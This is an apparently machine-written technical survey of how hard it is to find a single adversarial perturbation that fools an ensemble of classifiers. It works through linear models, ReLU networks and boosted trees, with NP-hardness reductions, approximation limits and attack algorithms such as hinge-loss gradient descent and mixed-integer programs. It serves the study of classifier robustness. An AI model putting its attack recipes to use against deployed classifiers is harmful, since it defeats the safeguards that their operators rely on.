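# The computational complexity of fooling an ensemble of classifiers with one perturbation

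## The problem and the complexity theory it needs

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that makes a classifier give the wrong label, such as a shift in every pixel of a photograph that is too slight for a person to see. Most of the literature deals with one classifier at a time. An ensemble is a finite set of classifiers, called members, for the same task. People build ensembles partly because they expect a perturbation that fools one member to fail on another. For a particular input, this expectation is wrong if a single perturbation within a stated size makes every member err. Deciding whether such a perturbation exists is NP-hard for neural networks, which means roughly that nobody knows a fast algorithm that gets every instance right, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

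### Classifiers, networks and budgets

A classifier assigns one of a finite set of labels to each input x, which is a list of d numbers such as pixel brightnesses. A linear classifier with two labels computes w·x + b, where w is a vector of weights and b is a number, and picks the label by the sign of the result. The boundary between the two labels is a line when d = 2 and a hyperplane in higher dimensions.

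A ReLU network stacks several such computations. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, adds a vector, and replaces every negative entry of the result with zero. The last step, max(t, 0), is the "rectified linear unit" (ReLU). The final layer has one output per label, and the network picks the label with the largest output. The network is a linear function once we fix which units output zero and which pass their input through, but r units allow up to 2^r such patterns. Two outputs can also tie for the largest. Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Classifier Ensembles*, leave the label undefined in that case and count it as an error. Their hardness proof depends on this convention because some of the classifiers it uses err only through ties.

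The attacker adds a vector v, the perturbation, to the input x, and a budget ε limits the norm of v. Three norms are common:

- The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute values of the entries.
- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of squares.
- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value of any entry.

For v = (0.3, −0.4), the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4. In two dimensions, the perturbations within a budget fill a diamond under ℓ1, a disc under ℓ2 and a square under ℓ∞. Gross and colleagues use ℓ1, while *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (Perdomo and Singer, 2019) works mainly with ℓ2. Research on images often uses an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, which lets each colour value change by at most 8 of its 255 steps.

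An instance of the main decision problem consists of the members c₁, …, c_m, an input x with true label y, and a budget ε in one of these norms. The problem is to decide whether there is a joint perturbation, meaning a v with ‖v‖ ≤ ε such that c_i(x + v) ≠ y for every i.

*Adversarial attacks for mixtures of classifiers* (Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre, 2023) describes the same problem geometrically. A member's vulnerability region is the set of points within the budget that it misclassifies, and a joint perturbation exists exactly when all members' regions share a point. With two members, there are four cases: neither has a vulnerability region, only one does, both do but the regions are disjoint, or the regions overlap. An ensemble designer who cannot make each member robust hopes for disjoint regions. For m members, *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial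 Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) assigns each perturbation a string of m zeros and ones that records which members it fools. There are 2^m such strings, and the main problem is to decide whether any perturbation within the budget gives the string of all ones.

### Four questions and the defenders they fit

Which question an attacker should ask depends on what the defender does with the members.

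**Fooling every member.** A joint perturbation succeeds whichever member the defender uses, even if the defender chooses after seeing the perturbed input. No real defender can choose that well, because doing so would require knowing the right label. Requiring one perturbation to fool every member is more natural when several organisations run different classifiers and the attacker wants one input that gets past them all. Even then, a defender who compares the members' outputs may notice the attack, because members can err in different ways. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a joint attack on an object detector and a segmentation model, which marks out image regions. The attack badly degraded both, but their outputs still disagreed enough for a consistency check to tell attacked images from clean ones.

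**Fooling members of a given total weight.** Each member i has a weight q_i, the weights sum to 1, and the problem is to decide whether one perturbation fools members with total weight at least β. This fits the randomized ensemble, which Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) define in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* as a classifier that draws member i with probability q_i, independently of the input. The attacker knows the weights but not the draw. The ensemble's expected error at x + v is the total weight of the members that v fools, so the attacker looks for the heaviest group of members whose vulnerability regions share a point. The attacker gains nothing by randomizing against fixed weights, as Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) observe in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*. The expected error under a random choice of perturbation is an average over the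 possible perturbations, and at least one of them does as well as the average.

**Fooling the combined prediction.** Many ensembles return one answer, either by averaging the members' scores or by majority vote. Averaging turns the ensemble into a single classifier. The average of linear classifiers is linear, and the average of ReLU networks is a larger ReLU network. An attack that fools the average may still leave many members correct. Perdomo and Singer point out that the average is wrong once the scores of the fooled members outweigh those of the rest, and that a few confident members can be enough for this. They attacked the average of five image classifiers on 100 photographs, and on 55 at least one of the five still gave the right label.

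Fooling a majority vote with two labels and equal weights is the weight question with a threshold just above one half. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that if the members' failures on an attacked input are independent and not too likely, the probability that the majority fails shrinks exponentially with the number of members. This result depends on independence, but an attacker who searches for a perturbation against all the members at once is trying to make their failures coincide.

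**Choosing a randomized attack.** In the last question, the attacker moves first and commits to a probability distribution over perturbations. The defender sees the distribution, but not which perturbation it will produce, and picks the member with the lowest error rate. That rate is the attack's misclassification value. Gross and colleagues illustrate it with a point in the plane and two linear classifiers. One errs if the point moves far enough left, the other if it moves far enough right. Any single perturbation leaves one classifier correct, so its value is 0. Going left or right with equal probability forces an error rate of 1/2 on both. A split of 0.2 and 0.8 has a value of only 0.2, because the defender picks the member that errs less often. According to Meunier and colleagues, randomizing helps when the attacker has to commit before the defender chooses.

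This question is equivalent to the first one when the attack's value must be 1. Gross and colleagues show that such a randomized attack exists if and only if a joint perturbation does, because when every member errs with certainty, each perturbation that the attack uses with positive probability must fool all of them.

A newer measure, from *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026), is the smallest number of perturbed inputs needed to compromise a given share of a pool of models. A model counts as compromised if at least one of the inputs fools it. A joint perturbation is the case in which one input compromises the whole pool. The success rate of attacks on individual models is a poor guide to how many inputs are needed. In one experiment, training 20 digit classifiers on labels from a common teacher model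 substantially reduced the estimated number of inputs needed to compromise 85% of the pool, but hardly changed the success rate of attacks on individual members.

### Three classifiers in the plane

A small example shows how all of these questions differ. The input x is at the origin of the plane, and three unit vectors w₁, w₂ and w₃ are at 120 degrees to one another, so w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 0. Member i is correct when v·w_i < 0.5 and errs otherwise. The budget is measured in the ℓ2 norm. The three boundary lines form an equilateral triangle around x, and every member is correct inside it.

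The smallest perturbation that fools member 1 is v = 0.5w₁, which goes straight to its boundary and has norm 0.5. To fool members 1 and 2 together, v must satisfy both v·w₁ ≥ 0.5 and v·w₂ ≥ 0.5, and adding these gives v·(w₁ + w₂) ≥ 1. Since w₁ + w₂ equals −w₃ and has length 1, v must have norm at least 1. The perturbation v = −w₃ has exactly this norm and reaches a corner of the triangle. For all three members, the inequalities add up to v·(w₁ + w₂ + w₃) ≥ 1.5, but the left side is zero for every v. No perturbation of any size can therefore fool all three members, although each member and each pair can be fooled.

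Now suppose the attacker randomizes with a budget of 0.8. Each perturbation fools at most one member, so the three error rates add up to at most 1 and the lowest is at most 1/3. Choosing among 0.5w₁, 0.5w₂ and 0.5w₃ with equal probability attains that bound. With a budget of 1, each perturbation can fool at most two members, so the error rates add up to at most 2 and the lowest is at most 2/3. Choosing among −w₁, −w₂ and −w₃ with equal probability attains this bound.

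A defender who draws a member uniformly at random faces the same two numbers, since the best single perturbation fools a weight of 1/3 at budget 0.8 and of 2/3 at budget 1. Perdomo and Singer treat the problem as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. This explains the match, because at equilibrium the error the attacker can guarantee equals the error to which the defender can limit the attacker. Unequal weights only hurt this defender. For example, with weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, one perturbation fools a weight of 1/2 at budget 0.8 and of 3/4 at budget 1.

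Whether a perturbation can fool the ensemble depends on how the members' predictions are combined. A majority vote fails at budget 1, where two members err. An ensemble that averages the scores v·w_i − 0.5 and errs when the average reaches zero never errs, because the average is −0.5 for every v. Multiplying member 1's score by ten changes none of that member's decisions, but it changes the sum of the scores to 9(v·w₁) − 6. The perturbation v = (2/3)w₁ then brings the sum to zero and fools the ensemble, while members 2 and 3 remain correct.

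| Budget (ℓ2) | Joint perturbation? | Most members one perturbation fools | Majority vote errs? | Average of unscaled scores errs? | Best randomized attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | no | 0 | no | no | 0 |
| from 0.5 to below 1 | no | 1 | no | no | 1/3 |
| 1 or more | no | 2 | yes | no | 2/3 |

### P, NP, coNP and 3-SAT

A few lines of algebra solve the problem for three ensemble members in the plane. Complexity theory studies how the work grows as instances get larger. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning its running time is at most a fixed power of the instance's length, such as its square or cube.

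The class NP contains the problems whose yes-answers come with short evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Finding the evidence may take far longer. For joint perturbations, the evidence is v, which the algorithm checks by computing its norm and running each member once on x + v. The perturbation v must also have a short description. Marro and Lombardi (2023) ensure this in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* by assuming that every input fits into a fixed number of bits, as digital images do.

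The classic problem in NP is 3-SAT. Its instances are formulas over variables that can be true or false. A literal is a variable or its negation, a clause joins three literals by "or", and the formula joins its clauses by "and". The question is whether some assignment of truth values makes every clause true. Take

(a or b or c) and (not a or not b or c) and (not a or b or not c).

Setting a and b true and c false makes all three literals in the second clause false, so the formula is false. Setting all three variables true satisfies it. Each of the three clauses rules out a different one of the eight possible assignments, so the other five satisfy the formula. Checking every assignment is easy with three variables, but a hundred variables have about 10³⁰ assignments, which is too many to check. Better algorithms solve many large formulas, but no known algorithm solves all of them in polynomial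 time.

A reduction is a fast translation of the instances of one problem into instances of another that preserves the yes-or-no answer. For example, an instance of the joint-perturbation question with m members becomes an instance of the weight question if each member gets weight 1/m and the threshold β is set to 1. A perturbation fools members of total weight 1 exactly when it fools them all. Any fast algorithm for the weight question would therefore also answer the joint question, so the weight question is at least as hard. This reduction does not work in the other direction, because a fast algorithm for the joint question need not handle thresholds below 1. For linear classifiers, the two questions do differ in difficulty.

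A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. 3-SAT is NP-complete. To prove that a new problem is NP-hard, it is enough to reduce 3-SAT, or any other known NP-hard problem, to it. A polynomial-time algorithm for a single NP-hard problem would put all of NP in P, so no such algorithm exists if P ≠ NP, as is conjectured.

The class coNP contains the problems whose *no*-answers have short, checkable evidence, as *yes*-answers do in NP. A standard example is the tautology problem of deciding whether a formula is true under every assignment. One assignment that makes the formula false proves a *no*, but a *yes* has no obvious short proof. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) uses a reduction from tautology to show that a question about ensembles is coNP-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems in coNP. Proving an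 ensemble robust requires showing that it has *no* joint perturbation, and deciding whether it has none is also in coNP.

### What a worst-case result claims

If a problem is NP-hard and P ≠ NP, no algorithm solves every instance correctly in polynomial time. NP-hardness describes a whole problem and not any particular ensemble, so the number of members, the input dimension or the size of the networks must grow across instances. NP-hardness alone does not rule out algorithms that are fast on most instances people care about, or that find good approximations.

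Marro and Lombardi prove that attacking a single ReLU network is NP-complete, but they acknowledge that they choose whatever networks the reduction needs, regardless of how likely training is to produce them. They still expect the result to matter in practice because trained networks can represent relations as intricate as Boolean formulas. In their experiments on small networks for digits and small photographs, however, heuristic attacks came close to the smallest perturbation, despite having no guarantee of finding it. A pool of seven attacks overestimated the true distance to the nearest error by only 2.04% to 4.65% on average.

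Worst-case hardness has also given defenders little protection in practice. The "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence combines predictions from several internal layers of one network, at several image resolutions. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) adapted standard attack techniques to this defence and cut its accuracy under attack from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories.

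A defender who relies on computational hardness needs the instances that actually arise to be hard, which NP-hardness alone does not guarantee. *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning* (2019) follows cryptographic practice and explicitly assumes that fooling a *randomly generated* binary classifier is difficult. It derives from this that an attacker who may submit only a limited number of queries, all fixed in advance, cannot fool an ensemble of such classifiers either.

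## Binary linear classifiers: fooling all is easy, fooling most is hard

For linear classifiers with two labels, a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether one perturbation fools every member of the ensemble. Deciding whether one perturbation can fool members with at least a given total weight is NP-hard, even when all weights are equal. Fooling every member means satisfying a fixed set of conditions, but an attacker who wants to fool as many as possible must also choose which conditions to satisfy, and the number of possible choices grows exponentially with the number of members.

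### Fooling every member

Suppose the true label of x is −1. (If it is +1, reverse the signs of every w_i and b_i.) Counting ties as errors, member i errs at x + v when w_i·(x + v) + b_i ≥ 0. Let g_i = −(w_i·x + b_i), which is positive when the member classifies x correctly. The member then errs exactly when

w_i·v ≥ g_i.

The perturbations that satisfy this inequality form a half-space, which is convex because it contains the whole segment between any two of its points. The perturbations within the budget also form a convex set, and any intersection of convex sets is convex. The attacker therefore needs a point in a single convex set. Changing the norm changes the budget constraint but not the inequalities w_i·v ≥ g_i, one per member.

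| Norm | Budget constraint on v = (v₁, …, v_d) | Type of problem |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | −ε ≤ v_j ≤ ε for every j | linear program |
| ℓ1 | −u_j ≤ v_j ≤ u_j for every j, and u₁ + … + u_d ≤ ε | linear program with d extra variables u_j |
| ℓ2 | v₁² + … + v_d² ≤ ε² | second-order cone program |

A linear program has only linear constraints, while a second-order cone program may also limit the Euclidean length of a vector. Standard algorithms solve both in polynomial time, the second to any desired precision. For ℓ2, Perdomo and Singer minimize v₁² + … + v_d² subject to the members' inequalities, then compare the shortest perturbation with the budget. Their ℓ∞ program, as printed, includes the upper bounds v_j ≤ ε but omits the lower bounds v_j ≥ −ε, which are needed to stop an attacker from darkening a pixel without limit.

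Convexity also gives short proofs that *no* joint perturbation exists. Take non-negative numbers λ₁, …, λ_m that sum to 1, and average the members' inequalities with these weights. Any joint perturbation must satisfy the result,

(λ₁w₁ + … + λ_m w_m)·v ≥ λ₁g₁ + … + λ_m g_m.

Under an ℓ2 budget, the left side is at most ε times the ℓ2 norm of the averaged weight vector. If this bound is smaller than the right side, no joint perturbation exists. For an ℓ∞ budget, the bound uses the ℓ1 norm instead, and for an ℓ1 budget, the ℓ∞ norm. Conversely, if no joint perturbation exists, convex duality guarantees that suitable λ_i exist. For the three classifiers in the plane, λ_i = 1/3 works.

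Since the averaged inequality describes a linear classifier, a joint perturbation exists exactly when the attacker can fool *every* weighted average of the members' scores. If no joint perturbation exists, some weighted average is robust at x.

Helly's theorem, a result about convex sets, implies that if every d + 1 members have a joint perturbation, then the whole ensemble has one. The three classifiers show that checking pairs is not enough in the plane.

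All of this assumes two labels. With more labels, a member can predict any of several wrong ones, and its vulnerability region need not be convex.

### Hitting an exact loss

When the members have weights q₁, …, q_m, the attacker wants the perturbation that fools members with the largest total weight, which Perdomo and Singer call a best response. The algorithm in their Theorem 1 finds it by exhaustive search. With two labels there are at most 2^m patterns of right and wrong answers, and the perturbations that produce a given pattern form a convex set. One quadratic program per pattern finds the shortest perturbation that produces it. Among the patterns whose shortest perturbation is within the budget, the attacker picks the one where the fooled members have the most total weight. With k labels the search covers k^m patterns.

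Theorem 2 of the same paper is meant to show that nothing much better is possible in general. It states that it is NP-complete to decide whether some perturbation within the budget makes the expected error *exactly* equal to a number B. The proof is a reduction from Subset Sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target.

Take the numbers 2, 3, 7 and 8 and the target 11. The reduction builds the following instance:

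- The input x is the origin of four-dimensional space, its true label is −1, and the ℓ2 budget is 1.
- There is one member per coordinate axis. Member i looks only at the i-th coordinate and errs when v_i is positive.
- Dividing the numbers by their sum, 20, gives the weights 0.10, 0.15, 0.35 and 0.40. The target becomes B = 0.55.

The attacker can choose the sign of each coordinate freely, so all sixteen patterns are available. The perturbation (−0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5) has length 1 and fools members 2 and 4, whose weights add up to 0.55, which corresponds to the solution 3 + 8 = 11. If the target were 14, no subset would sum to it, and no perturbation would produce an expected error of 0.70. In general, a perturbation with expected error B exists exactly when the Subset Sum instance has a solution.

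This proof has a serious limit, because an attacker has no reason to want an error of exactly 0.55. In the same instance, the perturbation (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) makes every coordinate positive and fools all four members. A small positive vector fools every member in every instance the reduction produces, so the largest reachable error is always 1, and a perturbation that reaches it is easy to find. Theorem 2 is correct as stated, but Perdomo and Singer's broader claim that computing an optimal attack is NP-hard does not follow from it.

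The difficulty in Theorem 2 also comes entirely from the arithmetic of the weights. A simple table-filling algorithm solves Subset Sum quickly when the numbers are small, so the hard instances need weights with many digits. If the coordinate members all had weight 1/m, the attacker could fool any number of them, and even the exact question would be trivial.

### Reaching at least a given loss

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues describe Theorem 2 as a weaker version of their own Theorem 3.1. That theorem considers binary linear members with equal weights, a budget ε and a threshold β, and states that it is NP-hard to decide whether an attacker can reach an expected error of *at least* β with a perturbation within the budget. They prove this by a reduction from the maximum feasible linear subsystem problem.

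*A Branch and Cut Algorithm for the Halfspace Depth Problem* (2009) defines this problem as finding the largest subset of linear constraints that a single point can satisfy, when no point satisfies them all. For the three classifiers in the plane, the largest such subset has two constraints.

The decision version that the proof uses consists of m inequalities θ_i·δ + b_i ≥ 0 and a fraction α. The question is whether some vector δ satisfies at least αm of the inequalities. The appendix of Gnecco Heredia and colleagues turns this into an attack in four steps:

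1. Put the input x at the origin and give it the true label 0.
2. Turn inequality i into a member that answers 1 when θ_i·x + b_i ≥ 0 and answers 0 otherwise. A perturbation δ fools this member exactly when δ satisfies inequality i.
3. Give every member weight 1/m. The expected error at δ is then the fraction of inequalities that δ satisfies.
4. The m boundaries cut the space into finitely many regions. Choose ε so large that the ball of radius ε around the origin meets every one of them, and set β = α.

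With this budget, the attacker can produce every pattern that any vector δ can produce. The attacker can therefore reach an expected error of at least β exactly when some δ satisfies at least αm inequalities.

The appendix treats the existence of a suitable ε as clear. A reduction must also be able to write ε down in polynomial time. This is possible because if a system of inequalities with rational coefficients has a solution, it has one whose entries are at most exponentially large in the length of the system, and numbers of that size need only polynomially many digits. The hardness also doesn't depend on a large absolute budget, since dividing every b_i by ε rescales the problem so that the budget is 1.

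The problem in Theorem 3.1 is hard because one must choose which members to fool. The weights are equal, so the hardness cannot come from their numerical values. It disappears at β = 1, where every member must be fooled and there is no choice to make.

Meunier and colleagues give a shorter argument for the same conclusion. Their ensemble consists of linear classifiers whose boundaries all pass through the origin, and the input is the origin, with true label +1. The attacker looks for a vector τ within the budget that satisfies θ_k·τ ≤ 0 for as many members k as possible. They identify this task with the known NP-hard problem of finding the linear classifier that makes the fewest errors on a set of training points. The members' weight vectors θ_k act as the data points, and the perturbation τ acts as the weights of the classifier to be found.

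As printed, however, the problem is trivial, because τ = 0 satisfies θ_k·τ ≤ 0 for every k and so gives the attacker an error of 1 without moving the input. The argument works only with strict inequalities, θ_k·τ < 0, which τ = 0 always violates. With that change the problem is indeed NP-hard, and the budget doesn't matter because shrinking a vector does not change which strict inequalities it satisfies.

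In the strict version, the number of members that stay correct under the best attack is the halfspace depth of the origin among the vectors θ_k. The halfspace depth of a point is the smallest number of data points in any closed half-space whose boundary passes through that point. *A Branch and Cut Algorithm for the Halfspace Depth Problem* shows that computing it amounts to finding a maximum feasible subsystem of strict inequalities, which is the form the strict version takes.

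### Approximate answers

An attacker might settle for fooling nearly as many members as possible. Without a budget, fooling at least half of them is easy. If a direction u is not parallel to any member's boundary, each member can be fooled by moving far enough along either u or −u. One of these two moves therefore fools members with at least half the total weight, which gives a factor-2 approximation. For the maximum feasible subsystem problem with inequalities, however, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation factor below some constant greater than 1 unless P = NP.

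Approximation is even harder when measured by the number of members that remain *correct*. If the best attack fools 99 of 100 members, an attack that fools 50 is within a factor of 2 by the number fooled, but it leaves 50 times as many members correct. *Resolving Infeasibility of Linear Systems* (2022) cites a result by Arora, Babai, Stern and Sweedyk that it is NP-hard to approximate, within any constant factor, the smallest number of linear *equations* to remove so that the rest are solvable.

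This result carries over to inequalities by a substitution that *The parameterized complexity of some geometric problems in unbounded dimension* (2009) also uses. The substitution replaces each equation a·v = b with the two inequalities a·v ≥ b and a·v ≤ b. Every v satisfies at least one of the two, and satisfies both exactly when the equation holds, so the number of violated constraints stays the same. It is therefore also NP-hard, with a sufficiently large budget, to estimate within any constant factor how many members survive the best attack.

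When the budget is small, even the factor of 2 is lost, because the attacker cannot move far enough. For the ℓ∞ norm, a short reduction from the independent set problem shows how much is lost. An independent set in a graph is a set of vertices with no edge between any two of them. In a graph with n vertices, finding a largest independent set is NP-hard, and so is coming within a factor of n^(1−δ) of its size for any fixed δ > 0.

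Any graph in which every vertex has at least one edge defines an ensemble of linear classifiers, with one input coordinate for each edge and one member for each vertex. For each edge, the member at one end has weight +1 on that coordinate, the member at the other end has weight −1, and all other members have weight 0. A member whose vertex has r edges errs when its weighted sum reaches r − 1/2, so every member is correct at v = 0. With an ℓ∞ budget of 1, each of the r terms in the sum is at most 1, so a member can err only if every term is at least 1/2. Two members that share an edge require opposite signs on its coordinate, so no perturbation can fool both. Members whose vertices form an independent set share no coordinates, so one perturbation can fool them all. The largest number of members that one perturbation can fool is therefore the size of the graph's largest independent set.

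For a path of three vertices, the construction gives three members in the plane:

- member 1 errs when v₁ ≥ 0.5,
- member 2 errs when −v₁ + v₂ ≥ 1.5,
- member 3 errs when −v₂ ≥ 0.5.

The perturbation (1, −1) fools members 1 and 3. An attacker who starts by fooling member 2 must keep v₁ at or below −0.5 and v₂ at or above 0.5, and so cannot also fool member 1 or member 3. If a hundred outer vertices are joined to one centre, an attacker who starts with the centre fools only one member, although another perturbation could fool a hundred.

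Approximation also becomes harder when each of the m constraints is two-sided, in the form ℓ_i ≤ a_i·v ≤ μ_i. *Graph Products Revisited* (2012) proves that no polynomial-time algorithm can come within a factor of m^(1−δ) of the largest number of satisfiable constraints, unless fast randomized algorithms can solve every problem in NP without error. Satisfying a single constraint already achieves a factor of m, so the bound is nearly tight.

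### Few members or few dimensions

The hardness proofs let both the number of members and the input dimension grow. Fixing either one makes the weight question polynomial.

The exhaustive search of Theorem 1 solves at most 2^m convex programs for an ensemble of m members, each in polynomial time, so the whole search takes polynomial time when m is fixed. Perdomo and Singer state this as Corollary 1 and argue that it covers the usual setting in research on adversarial examples, where a defender has fewer than about five classifiers. Five binary members require at most 32 programs, twenty about a million, and fifty about 10¹⁵. The corollary also covers randomized attacks, because their multiplicative-weights attack only requires solving the weight question repeatedly for different weights.

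If the number of members m grows only like the logarithm of the dimension d, the search remains polynomial, because 2^m is at most a fixed power of d. Perdomo and Singer say the problem becomes hard whenever m grows with d, which is slightly too early.

With a fixed input dimension, most of the 2^m patterns never occur. In general, m hyperplanes cut d-dimensional space into at most

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d)

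regions, where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j hyperplanes out of m. Three lines in the plane give at most 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 regions, while three members have 8 conceivable patterns. In the example of the three classifiers, the missing pattern is the one in which all three err. A hundred lines give at most 5,051 regions, compared with about 10³⁰ patterns. Points exactly on a boundary can add a few patterns, but for fixed d the total still grows no faster than a constant times m^d.

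An algorithm can list the patterns of right and wrong members that can occur by adding one member at a time. For each pattern found so far, it solves two convex programs to test whether a perturbation within the budget can produce that pattern with the new member wrong, and with it right. It keeps the extended patterns that pass and, once all members are added, picks the one with the greatest weight.

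The number of regions grows quickly with the exponent d. With a hundred members, ten dimensions already allow about 2 × 10¹³ regions. Once d is at least m, the formula gives the full 2^m, so there is no saving. The photographs in Perdomo and Singer's network experiments have 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 coordinates, far more than any ensemble has members.

A better algorithm is unlikely to remove d from the exponent. *The parameterized complexity of some geometric problems in unbounded dimension* proves that deciding whether some point satisfies a given number of n linear inequalities is W[1]-hard with respect to the dimension d. Under a standard assumption, this rules out a running time of f(d) times a fixed power of n, for any function f.

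A third easy case is when the attacker must fool all but at most r of the m members, for a fixed r. The attacker can try every way of leaving out r members and check whether one perturbation fools all the rest. This takes at most m^r attempts, which is polynomial in m.

Outside these cases, solvers for the maximum feasible subsystem problem can still be useful. *Faster Maximum Feasible Subsystem Solutions for Dense Constraint Matrices* (2021) lists several exact formulations. One is a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables must be whole numbers. For an attack under an ℓ1 or ℓ∞ budget, each member gets a variable z_i that is either 0 or 1, and the program maximizes q₁z₁ + … + q_m z_m subject to the budget and

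w_i·v ≥ g_i − M_i(1 − z_i).

Setting z_i = 1 requires v to fool member i, and setting z_i = 0 removes that requirement if M_i is large enough. Because the budget keeps w_i·v at or above −ε times the dual norm of w_i, it is enough to set M_i to g_i plus ε times that norm.

Another exact approach removes conflicts among the constraints. An irreducible infeasible subsystem is a set of constraints that no point satisfies, but that becomes satisfiable if any one of them is dropped. The three classifiers in the plane form such a set. *On the maximum feasible subsystem problem, Irreducible infeasible subsystems and their hypergraphs* explains that the solver must delete at least one constraint from every such set, so the task becomes a covering problem. The same paper proves that the smallest such set is itself very hard to approximate. For large instances, heuristics can instead solve a series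 of ordinary linear programs. *Faster Maximum Feasible Subsystem Solutions for Dense Constraint Matrices* reports that Chinneck's heuristics gave better results than a leading solver of their time, though they aren't guaranteed to reach the optimum.

### Gradient descent with a hinge loss

Attacks on neural networks use gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the input a little in the direction that reduces some loss function. The number of correct members is a poor choice of loss, because it stays constant until the input crosses a boundary and so gives no direction. Perdomo and Singer replace it with the reverse hinge loss, which for member i is

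max(g_i − w_i·v, 0).

This loss is the amount by which v falls short of fooling the member, and it is zero once the member errs. The attacker minimizes the weighted sum f(v) of these losses by projected gradient descent, which replaces v with the nearest point within the budget whenever a step takes it outside.

By Theorem 3, about ε²/δ² steps bring f to within δ of its minimum. The proof uses the fact that f is convex, so every local minimum is global. It also uses the fact that, if each w_i has length 1, f changes by at most the distance v moves. By a standard theorem, the loss at the average of the points visited in T steps is then at most ε/√T above the minimum. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, 10,000 steps are enough, whatever the dimension and the number of members. If a joint perturbation exists, the minimum of f is zero, so the descent reaches a loss of at most δ.

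A loss of at most δ does not guarantee that every member errs. With ten equally weighted members and f(v) = 0.01, for example, one member may fall short by 0.1 while the other nine err, or all ten may fall short by 0.01 and still be correct. Only a loss of exactly zero guarantees that v fools every member, and Theorem 3 does not bound the number of steps needed to reach zero.

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues overlook this gap in the proof behind their lattice climber attack, which adds members to the attack one at a time. In Lemma A.1, they claim that the average hinge loss of m members takes only finitely many values and that the smallest positive one is 1/m. If so, more than ε²m² steps would push the loss below 1/m and therefore to zero. But the hinge loss varies continuously and can take any small positive value; only the fraction of members fooled changes in steps of 1/m.

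The argument does work if some perturbation v within the budget fools every member with slack γ > 0, meaning that w_i·v ≥ g_i + γ for every i. The attacker can then aim past the boundaries by minimizing the average of max(g_i + γ − w_i·v, 0). Once this average falls below γ/m, no term can reach γ, so w_i·v > g_i for every i and every member errs. By the bound above, this takes somewhat more than ε²m²/γ² steps. The step count in Lemma A.1 corresponds to γ = 1, but when the weight vectors have length 1, the largest possible slack is always less than ε and can be zero. For example, at budget 1, the only perturbation that fools members 1 and 2 of the three classifiers is the corner −w₃, which lies exactly on both boundaries. Linear or quadratic programming handles such cases without requiring slack.

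When no joint perturbation exists, a low hinge loss may be a poor indicator of how many members err. For the three classifiers with equal weights, the shortfalls 0.5 − v·w_i always add up to 1.5, because the vectors w_i sum to zero. The loss f is therefore at least 0.5 everywhere, and it equals 0.5 throughout the triangle, including the centre, where every member is correct, and the corners, where two members err. Gradient descent that starts at x stays there because the gradient is zero, even when the budget is large enough to reach a corner.

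## One classifier for each clause of a 3-SAT formula

Fooling an ensemble of two-label linear classifiers is easy because the perturbations that fool each member form a convex set. The problem becomes NP-hard once a member can be fooled in several unrelated ways, even if every member is tiny. The simplest proofs build one member for each clause of a 3-SAT formula. A perturbation represents an assignment of truth values, and it fools a member when the assignment makes that member's clause true. Fooling every member therefore means satisfying the formula.

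### Decision trees that add up their scores

A well-known reduction of this kind concerns decision trees. A decision tree tests whether particular features are above set thresholds, and the results lead to a leaf that holds the tree's output. Boosted ensembles, popular for tabular data, add the numerical outputs of many trees and choose the label by the sign of the sum. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, prove that deciding whether any input gives a positive sum is NP-complete.

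The reduction turns a formula with m clauses into m trees. Feature i stands for variable i, and a value above 0.5 means "true". The tree for a clause tests the clause's three variables in turn. Exactly one path makes all three literals false, and it ends in a leaf with value −m. Every other leaf has value 1. If an input satisfies every clause, the sum is m. If it violates a clause, that clause's tree contributes −m and the other trees contribute at most m − 1 in total, so the sum is at most −1.

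The formula (a or b or c) and (not a or not b or c) and (not a or b or not c) gives three trees, each with one leaf that holds −3. An input with a and b above 0.5 and c below 0.5 violates the second clause, so the trees' outputs sum to 1 − 3 + 1 = −1. If all three features are above 0.5, the sum is 3.

An attacker who starts from an input with a negative sum has to find one with a positive sum. This is hard even with no limit on the size of the change, so the argument does not involve a norm. Kantchelian and colleagues nevertheless solved the evasion problem exactly for ordinary trained ensembles by writing it as a mixed-integer linear program, with a 0/1 variable for each threshold test and another variable for each leaf. In their comparison of models on a digit recognition task, tree ensembles had competitive accuracy but were the easiest to evade.

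The reduction concerns the combined prediction. The leaf with −m lets any one tree override the others in the sum, so the sum can express the condition that *every* clause is true. In a majority vote, no single member can override the rest, but *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* gets the same effect by adding members with fixed votes. A formula with n clauses becomes a vote among 2n − 1 members, one for each clause and n − 1 that always vote "false". The result is "true" only if all n clause members vote "true". For a formula that joins n terms by "or", the n − 1 added members always vote "true" instead, so one true term is enough for a majority.

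This encoding works for linear members as well as for trees if every feature is 0 or 1. For example, the clause (a or not b or c) becomes the test a + (1 − b) + c ≥ 1/2. With real-valued features, the test does not represent the clause, because an input with every feature at 1/2 passes the test for every clause, even when no assignment satisfies all the clauses.

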